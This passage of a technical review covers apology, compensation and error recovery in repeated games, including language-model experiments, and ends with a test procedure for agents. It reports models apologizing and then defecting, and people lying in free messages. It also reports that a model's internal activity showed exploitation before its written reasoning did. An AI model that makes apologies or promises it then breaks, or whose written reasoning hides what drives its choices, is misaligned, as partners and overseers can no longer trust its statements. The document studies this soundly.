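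Reports can be useful even when nobody can verify them. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, describe equilibria in which players cross-check each other's reports, combine them into a score, and are more likely to punish when the score is low. This works only if players' signals agree more closely when everyone cooperates than when someone defects, so that a player who has defected doesn't know which report would match the others. In a laboratory experiment, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) used an extreme version of this signal structure, in which two players' signals are identical if both choose the same action and independent otherwise. A difference between the signals therefore proves that the actions differed.

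Ordinary misreadings don't have this property. If they affect each agent independently, Y knows its own move and can report whichever move suits it. To cross-check reports, the agents need a signal that depends on what both did. For example, each could test a dataset they built together, if their results would agree closely only when both had done their share.

In theory, messages matter less for implementation errors. Awaya and Krishna note that when all players see the same signals, public messages don't change the set of equilibrium payoffs. Sugaya later proved that very patient players can cooperate without communicating even when signals are private. Awaya and Krishna's own result shows that communication can be necessary for players with a fixed level of patience. These results concern which outcomes are possible in equilibrium, and players may still need messages to find a cooperative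 one.

### Why an apology should cost something

After an implementation error, both agents know who defected, but the one harmed can't be sure why. If honest agents always apologize for accidents and cheats always apologize for deliberate defections, an apology doesn't change the probability that the defection was an accident.

Requiring a payment with an apology can remove the incentive to defect deliberately and then apologize. With the standard payoffs, a partner that defects, apologizes and escapes retaliation gets 5 points instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. If it has to pay more than T − R = 2 points for forgiveness, it gains nothing by defecting. An honest agent pays only for its mistakes, and in return it keeps the benefits of cooperation. A payment of 2.5 points leaves each agent with 2.5 for the round, so they share the loss equally.

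Contrite tit-for-tat already includes compensation of this kind, because the agent gives up 3 points by accepting one retaliation. But the retaliation also reduces the two agents' combined score for that round from 6 points to 5, while a transfer leaves the total unchanged.

Rosenstock and O'Connor's *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (2018) describes apology as a way for reciprocators to escape a spiral of retaliation. It cites models in which apology works if it lowers the apologizer's payoff, is impossible to fake, or some combination of the two. Otherwise, fake apologizers exploit trusting partners, as *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) explains. For a software agent, an error notice signed by the service that failed would be hard to fake.

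Compensation can also create a reason to lie. If an agent pays 2.5 points for every defection its partner reports, the partner can earn that amount with each false report. The agent should therefore pay only for defections that appear in its own log or in an independent record.

Apologizing early usually requires less compensation. In the earlier example of Peysakhovich and Lerer's payoff threshold, compensation of just over 3.5 points would restore cooperation after 10 rounds of mutual defection, but after 50 rounds it would take more than 77.5 points.

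### How large the payment has to be

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, studied when costly apologies spread in a population of 100 players who copy successful strategies. In each round, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. Before a game of about ten rounds, a player can pay 0.25 points to propose that both cooperate throughout. If the other accepts, a player who later defects owes 4 points and the agreement ends. Implementation errors flip either 1% or 10% of moves in the main comparisons. At the 10% rate, about 70% of games between two honest players include at least one mistaken defection.

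When players could not apologize, the most successful ones proposed an agreement and kept to it, but once it broke, even by mistake, they usually defected for the rest of the game. The researchers then let a player who had defected keep the agreement going by paying its partner. Which players did best depended on the size of the payment.

| Payment | Most successful players |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Fakes, which enter agreements, defect throughout and apologize each time |
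| Between 1 and 4 | Players who cooperate, apologize for mistakes and forgive |
| From 4 to about 7, at 10% noise | The same players, but with a smaller advantage |
| Above about 7, at 10% noise | Players who cooperate but take revenge after any defection |

When the payment was too small, players cooperated less than when they could only take revenge. The minimum payment is calculated from T − R, which in this game equals the 1-point cost of cooperating. The payment has to be slightly higher, about 1.19 points, against fakes that accept agreements but never pay to propose one.

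In another version, players chose how much to offer for their own mistakes and how much to demand for the mistakes of others. Demanding more than they would offer was always a bad strategy. Two copies of an agent that did this would reject each other's apologies.

Players in this model always pay what they owe, but software agents might not, so a third party may need to hold a deposit. A prior agreement also seems to matter because, according to *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, apologies are uncommon between players who have made no commitment to each other, especially when apologizing is costly.

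### How people use free messages

In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) tested free messages with 312 people. The game had the same chance of another round and the same rate of implementation errors as the main sessions of Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment. In half of the sessions, each player had to send a message stating which move they had chosen. The message always arrived correctly, and the partner saw it together with the actual move.

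| | Benefit 1.5 times cost | Benefit 2 times cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intended cooperation without messages | 25% | 33% |
| Intended cooperation with messages | 21% | 44% |
| Messages that matched the intended move | 68% | 78% |
| Claims to have meant well after a defection that were true | 8% | 24% |

Messages increased cooperation when it was worth more and seemed to reduce it when it was worth less, although the reduction could be due to chance. More than 90% of the people who could send messages lied at least once, almost always by defecting and claiming to have cooperated.

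Even so, the messages carried some information. Judging by how often people intended to cooperate, about 10% of the defections at the higher ratio were accidents. Among defections that came with a free claim of good intentions, the share was 24%, so the claim was still probably false.

People took the partner's record into account. At the higher ratio, 52% forgave a defection that came with a claim of good intentions if the partner had cooperated and reported it in the previous round. The share was 16% if the partner had defected and made the same claim the round before. When a partner who had previously cooperated admitted choosing defection, 29% cooperated anyway.

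### Free messages between language models

Messages have had similarly mixed effects on language models. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let four agents running different models exchange a single word before playing a stag hunt, a game in which players do best if all cooperate and nobody gains by defecting when the others cooperate. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7%.

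In a ten-round game where agents contributed to a common pool and could punish each other, the effect of messages depended on how much the game multiplied contributions. With a multiplier of 4, messages raised the contribution rate from 55% to 100% and average payoffs from 458 to 480. With a multiplier of 1.6, they raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184 to 128. Agents that signaled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. None of these games included flipped or misread moves, or a breakdown in cooperation for the agents to repair.

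### Apologies between language models

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested apologies after a defection directly. They used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, and always paired a model with a copy of itself. Each of the 8,640 game records followed these steps:

1. The researchers told both agents how the last round had ended. In 7,680 records, the agents also received the outcome of one earlier round and learned who had apologized after it.
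2. Each agent decided whether to apologize. It could write up to 30 words and had to choose a reason from a list.
3. In 480 records, an agent that apologized could also take over some of its partner's penalty points.
4. Both agents saw each other's decisions and then chose their next move.

The payoffs were penalty points, so lower was better. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 2 points and mutual defection gave each 6. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other got 10. Two other versions changed the penalties for mutual outcomes. The scenarios contained no implementation or perception errors. Each agent learned from the prompt which move it had chosen, so any apology for defecting was for a chosen move.

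GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologized after defecting, whether or not their partner had also defected, and rarely apologized otherwise. Mistral also apologized after its partner had exploited it, and always did so when it had no earlier history. Claude sometimes apologized after mutual cooperation.

The next table shows how often each agent cooperated after a free apology. "Partner" is the other copy of the model, which had cooperated in the unilateral case.

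| Model | After unilateral defection: apologizer | After unilateral defection: partner | After mutual defection: apologizer | After mutual defection: partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

After mutual defection, an apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini nearly always came with cooperation. After unilateral defection, the apologizer cooperated, but the partner it had exploited often defected. Mistral defected after about half of its apologies in both situations. After mutual defection, it cooperated far more often when it had not apologized (94%). Claude was more likely to cooperate if it had apologized. Without an apology, it cooperated 41% of the time after unilateral defection and 51% after mutual defection.

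The agents' stated reasons were no better at predicting whether both would cooperate. When agents gave "repair trust" as their reason after defecting alone, both copies of Claude cooperated in about 74% of cases, but both copies of Mistral cooperated in only 23%.

Compensation had equally uneven results. The next table covers the 30 trials per model that followed a unilateral defection and allowed agents to offer a transfer. All four models apologized in every trial.

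| Model | Apologies with a transfer | Average transfer | Both cooperated, with a transfer | Both cooperated, without a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | Only one trial |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | No trials |

After mutual defection, only Mistral offered compensation. It did so in all 30 trials, and its offers averaged 2 points, but 21 of the trials still ended in mutual defection.

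Gemini's results are the best evidence that compensation can persuade an exploited partner to cooperate. Gemini cooperated after apologizing whether or not it had paid, but its partner always cooperated when Gemini paid and rarely when it didn't. This difference is too large to attribute to chance. However, Gemini chose when to pay, so the payments may not have caused the difference.

Claude and Mistral often defected even after offering more compensation than the minimum in Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' model. Defecting while the other agent cooperated saved 2 penalty points in two of the three payoff versions and 5 in the third, and both models' average transfers were above 3. However, the experiment ended after the next move, and the transfers described in the prompt never counted toward a later score, so the test can't show how the agents would behave if compensation used up something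 they needed.

Some of the broken promises look like confusion. The prompt called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", but Claude sometimes proposed that both agents cooperate by choosing Option A. In the 30 trials of the compensation experiment where Mistral's partner had exploited it, Mistral apologized, recommended Option A, and then chose it. The partner cooperated in 21 of those trials. A developer who read only the apology would have expected Mistral to cooperate.

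The experiment covers only one move after the apology, so it can't show whether cooperation lasted. The agents hadn't played the rounds they were apologizing for, and they never played against a different model. A real dispute between two companies' agents would probably differ in all of these ways.

### A procedure for accepting an apology

An agent that receives an apology can combine these safeguards as follows:

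1. **Compare the logs.** Both agents commit to their logs of the disputed rounds before revealing them. They look for the first defection or the first entry that differs, because later defections may be retaliation.
2. **Check the explanation.** If the logs agree that the partner defected, the agent asks for evidence of a failure, such as an error notice from the tool. If they disagree, it checks the disputed entry against a delivery receipt. Without evidence, it accepts the explanation only if the partner's total number of excuses fits the noise rate.
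3. **Ask for compensation.** If the partner did defect, it should pay more than T − R, for example 2.5 points with the standard payoffs. A partner that can't pay can accept one retaliation instead. Nobody owes anything for a cooperative move that the other agent misread.
4. **Secure the payment.** A third party holds it until the agent receiving the apology has cooperated. This protects the apologizer from a partner that takes the compensation and keeps defecting, as Mistral's copies usually did.
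5. **Name the round and the action.** "Both send the complete dataset in round 12" leaves less room for confusion than "let's cooperate" or "let's choose Option B".
6. **Resume together.** Both agents cooperate in the named round, whatever happened in the round before, and then return to their usual rule. If being exploited would be very costly, they start with a small part of the task. If the partner defects again, the agent keeps the payment and requires independent evidence before it accepts another apology.

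## Testing how language-model agents behave after a breakdown

Ufeoshi and colleagues recorded only the move right after each apology. To find out whether a language model returns to cooperation and keeps cooperating, researchers have to follow whole games, including games without messages. In the earliest such experiment, GPT-4 seemed unforgiving, partly because of how the researchers set up the game.

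### GPT-4 and a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection. The result stayed the same when the researchers changed the order of the options, their labels and the currency of the payoffs. The final version of the paper came out in 2025, but its results describe a 2023 model.

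Defecting was also the best reply in that game. The prompt gave GPT-4 the number of rounds, and the program cooperated from round 2 onward whatever GPT-4 did, so forgiving the program could only lose GPT-4 points. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds when the researchers told it exactly how the program would play.

The researchers then added to the prompt that the other player could sometimes make mistakes. Instead of retaliating permanently as before, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3, a recovery time of two rounds. However, the other player was a program that never retaliated, so the experiment couldn't show whether GPT-4 would have stopped defecting against a partner that did.

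Some other models of that period forgave more easily. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play 100-round games against programs that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the program defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the program always cooperated.

A program that defects at random in 10% of rounds looks exactly like an unconditional cooperator whose moves fail 10% of the time. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 could therefore tolerate frequent implementation errors, but a partner could also have defected on purpose in a quarter of all rounds without losing much of their cooperation.

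### GPT-5.2 against people

In *Playing Against the Machine*, 180 people each played seven games against GPT-5.2. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so games lasted five rounds on average. GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated in the first round. In games without chat, cooperation broke down 64% of the time, and the person defected first in 99.6% of those cases.

GPT-5.2 then defected for an average of 2.4 rounds, and in about six cases out of ten it kept defecting until the game ended. Many of the long punishments were probably ordinary reciprocity, although the researchers see this behavior as consistent with GPT-4's refusal to forgive. They estimate that GPT-5.2 played tit-for-tat in 90% of cases without chat and grim trigger in only 8%. Tit-for-tat keeps defecting for as long as its partner does, and they estimate that 40% of the people in these games always defected and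 another 40% played grim trigger.

If that estimate is right, GPT-5.2 would return to cooperation with a person who cooperated first. Two copies of it would still be poor at repairing errors, because a single failed or misread move would start the usual alternating defections. The experiment couldn't test this, since every move was carried out and reported correctly.

Chat before the first round cut the share of games with a breakdown from 64% to 27%. Chat before every round didn't lower that share further, but it shortened the punishment to an average of 0.85 rounds. Messages therefore seem to help after a breakdown as well as before one. However, the comparison is between different groups of people, and those who could chat also defected less.

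In Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment, which supplied the design, people played each other with noise added. Each move produced a signal that was correct 90% of the time, and payoffs were based on the signal. Where both players saw the same signals, it was as if 10% of moves had been carried out wrongly. Repeating the experiment with a language model and keeping the noise would directly test whether the model can restore cooperation after such errors.

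### When a model mistakes tit-for-tat for a permanent defector

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it chooses a move, which can help researchers see where a decision goes wrong. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a fairly small 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed programs, with the standard payoffs and no errors. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round and listed the last ten rounds.

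The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it which kind of opponent it was facing and what it would do. The table compares its answers before any reasoning with its answers after the full reasoning. The last two columns give the average probability it assigned to the best move.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Best move, before | Best move, after |
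|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning improved the model's choice against every program except tit-for-tat, where it halved the model's probability of cooperating. In 95% of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying tit-for-tat, it had identified the program correctly earlier in the same reasoning. In one such round, the model had identified the program as tit-for-tat, then came across one of its own earlier defections in the log and changed its answer.

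As mutual defections filled the log, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a program that always defects. The model's average probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always faulty reasoning. After ten rounds of mutual defection, a ten-round log is the same for both programs, and only a cooperative move by the model would reveal the difference.

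Making that move would have been worthwhile. With a 70% chance of another round, two offers to tit-for-tat followed by steady cooperation yield an expected 7 points, while continued defection yields 3.3. Against a permanent defector, two offers yield 1.7 points less than continued defection. The offers are therefore worthwhile if the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is above about 32%. In the last ten rounds, the model's estimate of that chance still averaged 43%, but this average combines games in which the estimate was high with games in which it was close to zero.

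The researchers also translated the model's internal activity into words it was close to producing. In one game against tit-for-tat, "exploit" and related words appeared among these about 600 tokens before the model wrote anything about exploitation. A developer who reads only the written reasoning may therefore miss some of what led to a retaliation. However, tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model started every conflict in these games, and they don't show how it would reason after a partner's failed move.

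### Longer histories can make recovery harder

A longer log would preserve evidence that the partner once reciprocated, but also every old defection. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see, from none to 80. Copies of seven open models played four cooperation games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round.

Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or more throughout. The prisoner's dilemma produced the largest fall that the paper's main text reports, from 92.1% to 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B when its history grew from 2 rounds to 80. Most of the other models cooperated steadily in that game, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. (The paper puts Mistral-7B in both groups.)

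Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional stray defection triggers retaliation, and that the record of both stays in the prompt for dozens of rounds and encourages more defection. To test whether the prompt's length caused the defection, they replaced the real history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation. Cooperation largely returned, so the cause was the history's content. A developer couldn't use this as a repair, because an agent with a false record would also keep cooperating with a real defector.

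The same mechanism could make perception errors especially harmful to language models. A tit-for-tat player responds only to the previous round, but an agent that sees 80 rounds would keep reading about a defection that never happened, while its partner's log showed cooperation in that round.

Showing the model only the last few rounds would limit this, but an agent needs a long record to catch a partner that occasionally defects on purpose. Hutter's test, for example, compares defections over 100 or more cooperative moves. An ordinary program could keep the full log, do the counting, and give the model the result along with a few recent rounds.

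Training can also help. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all taken from one of the four games. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in a cooperative move, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. Before using such a model, a developer would need to know how it treats a permanent defector.

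Cooperation usually declined less when the researchers had the models choose without writing out their reasoning. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that, among small open models, reasoning models tended to put short-term gains ahead of lasting cooperation, while models trained mainly to follow instructions often failed to retaliate at all. A brief reminder to maximize the total over all rounds made several of the reasoning models more reciprocal.

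This may be a weakness of small models more than of reasoning itself, since GPT-5.2 also reasons before it answers and rarely defected first.

### Strategies that models write in advance

Instead of having a model choose every move, a developer can ask it to write a strategy and then run that strategy as code. Willis and colleagues tested strategies of this kind from two earlier models in 2025, and Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated their procedure with four newer ones:

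1. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and then turned them into code. It did this under three kinds of prompt. One used the language of game theory, one disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and one had the model criticize and rewrite its first attempt.
2. The strategies played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. In the noisy version, implementation errors flipped 10% of each player's moves.
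3. A simulated population of 12 agents, each aggressive, cooperative or neutral, then evolved. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, until only one type remained. There were 500 such runs for each condition.

The table shows how often the aggressive type took over. If payoffs made no difference, each type's chance of taking over would equal its starting share. For the aggressive type, that is 33% when the three types start in equal numbers and 67% when eight of the 12 agents are aggressive.

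| Model and prompt | Equal start, no noise | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, game theory | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, disguised | 5% | 28% | 32% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewritten | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, game theory | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, disguised | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
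| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten | 21% | 36% | 56% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, game theory | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | 19% | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewritten | 27% | 32% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, game theory | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, disguised | 12% | 31% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, rewritten | 4% | 25% | 28% | 60% |

Noise helped the aggressive type in every row. When the types started with equal shares, noise raised the aggressive type's average takeover rate from 13% to 29%, although the rate stayed below its starting share in nine of the twelve combinations.

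With noise and a starting share of 67%, the aggressive type took over in 52% to 77% of runs. The average was 64.5%, slightly below the starting share, so aggression brought almost no advantage or disadvantage on average. Without noise, the same majority took over in only 42% of runs. Noise therefore removed most of the advantage that had let cooperative and neutral strategies win from a minority position.

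Three combinations ended above 67%, though the paper's text mentions only two. The third ended at 70%, and that 3-point margin is within the sampling error of about 4 points. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly rewarded aggression, and it did so under two of its three prompts.

Strategies that are strongly affected by noise can still do well under it. GPT-5.4 Mini's rewritten strategies had the largest drop in cooperative takeovers from an equal start, from 70% to 42%, but 42% was still the second-highest rate of the twelve under noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 6 points on average, compared with 13 for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the earlier study. Zúñiga Bolívar calculates that this difference could easily be due to chance.

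"Aggressive" also refers to what the model was asked to write, and the strategies didn't always behave that way. Claude's rewritten aggressive strategies averaged 2.43 points against each other without noise, much closer to the score for mutual cooperation than to the score for mutual defection. Gemini 3.1 Pro's original aggressive strategies cooperated with each other 41% of the time. A population taken over by such strategies may therefore still be cooperating.

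For each combination, all 500 runs used the same 75 strategies, so a second set of strategies from the same model might give different results. Each model also coded its own strategies, so differences between companies could partly be differences in programming. The study reports only which type took over, not how quickly any pair of strategies recovered from an error.

### How much depends on the prompt

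The prompt's layout can affect cooperation more than most of the factors above. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds with the standard payoffs, 30 times per condition. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the prompt described the agent as a strategic player in a plain paragraph, but in only 23.0% when the same description was a bulleted list.

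The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced. The researchers tried three layouts for the description of the agent and presented the game in neutral terms, in moral terms, or in terms of risk. They also showed the history as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
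|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the agent's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Presentation of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

In the last row, only the GPT-5.2 figure is statistically significant. This suggests that giving a model a summary of the history is fairly safe, while making small changes to its role description is not.

Tests against fixed programs can understate the problem. Switching from a paragraph to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple programs, but by 75 points against a copy of itself. A copy responds to each extra defection with defections of its own. The switch also had a larger effect on Claude and Gemini when they played copies of themselves, but a smaller one on DeepSeek.

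The same team used this design in an earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. In the earlier paper, the team reports that one change shifted cooperation by 76 points in one model and by 1 point in another. They argue that stronger claims should hold across more variations of the prompt.

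Neither paper introduced errors, so the effect of layout on recovery is unknown. Still, a developer who tests one prompt and deploys another can't assume the result carries over.

### A test procedure

These experiments covered error-free games, random defections or implementation errors, but none covered perception errors, in which the two agents receive different reports of the same round. The procedure below covers both implementation and perception errors and can be run on any agent that chooses its moves one round at a time.

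1. **Check that the agent can read its log.** Fontana and colleagues asked their models questions such as which move a player made in round 5. An agent that gets these wrong may fail the later tests without being unforgiving.
2. **Force one error during cooperation.** After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, change a single move or a single report. There are four cases: the agent's move fails, the partner's move fails, the agent misreads the partner, or the partner misreads the agent.
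3. **Start other games in mutual defection.** Give the agent a log of ten rounds in which both players defected, then let it play 40 more.
4. **Vary the noise rate.** Run longer games at ε = 0, 1%, 5% and 10%, with implementation errors in some and perception errors in others.
5. **Vary the partner.** Use a copy of the agent, tit-for-tat, a permanent defector and a learner. In *CoopEval*, the cooperation that models achieved through repeated play fell sharply when their co-players varied, so good results with one partner are not enough.
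6. **Repeat everything with different prompts.** Change the layout of the agent's description, the number of past rounds it sees, and whether the prompt mentions that partners can make mistakes.

In the perception-error games, the false report has to include a payoff that matches the false move, because the true payoff would reveal the error. The false entry also has to stay in the agent's log for the rest of the game.

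Most language-model agents have access only to what is in their prompt, so a prepared log of the first ten rounds usually works as well as real play. But an agent that keeps its earlier reasoning should play those rounds itself.

The learner needs a series of matches, because the kind of exploitation DUOS achieved develops slowly. Fifty matches of 20 rounds, as in the experiment with DUOS, would be enough to see whether the agent's payoff declines.

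For each game, the developer records the recovery time, the share of rounds in which both agents cooperate, and the exploitation loss. Recovery time is easiest to compare across cases if it is always counted from the forced error. In some games, cooperation will never recover, so the median recovery time and the share of games that recover within ten rounds are more useful than an average.

Recording how often the agent cooperates after each of the four outcomes also helps. Jung and colleagues take the cooperation rate after mutual cooperation and subtract the rate after the partner has exploited the agent. This difference is 0 for an unconditional cooperator, 1 for tit-for-tat and 2/3 for generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3. Grim trigger also scores 1, so the difference doesn't show whether an agent ever returns to cooperation. The cooperation rate after mutual defection shows whether the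 agent leaves a deadlock without waiting for its partner.

Before testing a language model, the developer should run a few simple rules whose results are known. Two contrite tit-for-tat players should recover from a failed move in two rounds but, without further errors, never recover from a misreading. If they do recover from a misreading, the software is probably giving both players the true record. Win-stay, lose-shift players should recover from a failed move in two rounds and from a misreading in three.

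Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/4 is a good standard for the noisy games because it is simple and safe against exploitation. These are its long-run points per round when it plays a copy of itself. Plain tit-for-tat gets 2.25 in every case.

| Noise rate | Implementation errors | Perception errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.96 | 2.97 |
| 5% | 2.82 | 2.87 |
| 10% | 2.69 | 2.78 |

At 1% noise, two players make only about two errors in 100 rounds, so these games have to be long or numerous. The forced-error games also need many repetitions. If an agent recovers in 27 of 30 games, its true recovery rate could plausibly be from 74% to 97%. If it recovers in 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 83% and 94%.

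### A worked example

The agent's results in this table are invented, while the figures for generous tit-for-tat are calculated. The agent makes two offers in a row when it starts in mutual defection, and it accepts retaliation after its own failed moves. Each row covers 100 games without further errors, and "recovered" means that both players cooperated again within ten rounds. The agent passes a row if it does at least as well as generous tit-for-tat.

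| Test | Partner | Agent | Median recovery time | Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/4 | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's move fails | Copy | 97% recovered | 2 rounds | 94% recovered | Yes |
| Partner's move fails | Tit-for-tat | 43% recovered | 13 rounds | 76% recovered | No |
| Agent misreads partner | Copy | 63% recovered | 7 rounds | 94% recovered | No |
| Partner misreads agent | Tit-for-tat | 40% recovered | 14 rounds | 76% recovered | No |
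| Start in mutual defection | Tit-for-tat | 98% recovered | 2 rounds | 58% recovered | Yes |
| Start in mutual defection | Copy | 97% recovered | 1 round | 89% recovered | Yes |
| Start in mutual defection | Permanent defector | 5.8 points lost in 40 rounds | – | 10 points lost | Yes |

All three failures occur because the agent forgives only about one in ten defections that it did nothing to provoke. The recovery rate is higher in the third row because the copy also forgives occasionally, which gives the pair twice as many chances to recover. A developer who tested only the agent's own failed moves and games that start in mutual defection would have missed the problem.

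Forgiving one unprovoked defection in four would raise recovery in the second and fourth rows to about 76%, but the agent would then lose 11.5 points to a permanent defector, more than the limit of 10. If it also stopped forgiving after 20 more consecutive defections, it would lose about 7 points and pass the test in every row.

The test with the learner needs its own limits, because the result for generous tit-for-tat depends on how the learner works. Over the last ten matches, the agent should average more than the 1 point per round it could get by always defecting. The learner should average no more than 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. For example, an agent that averaged 2.6 points while the learner averaged 2.9 would pass.

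To pass, the agent has to meet these limits with every version of the prompt, not just on average. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with one version and 23.0% with another, so its average of about 61% is far from both. Testing one version on the seven rows above takes about 40,000 model calls, so it makes sense to start with 30 games per row for every version and run the full 100 only for those that come close to passing.
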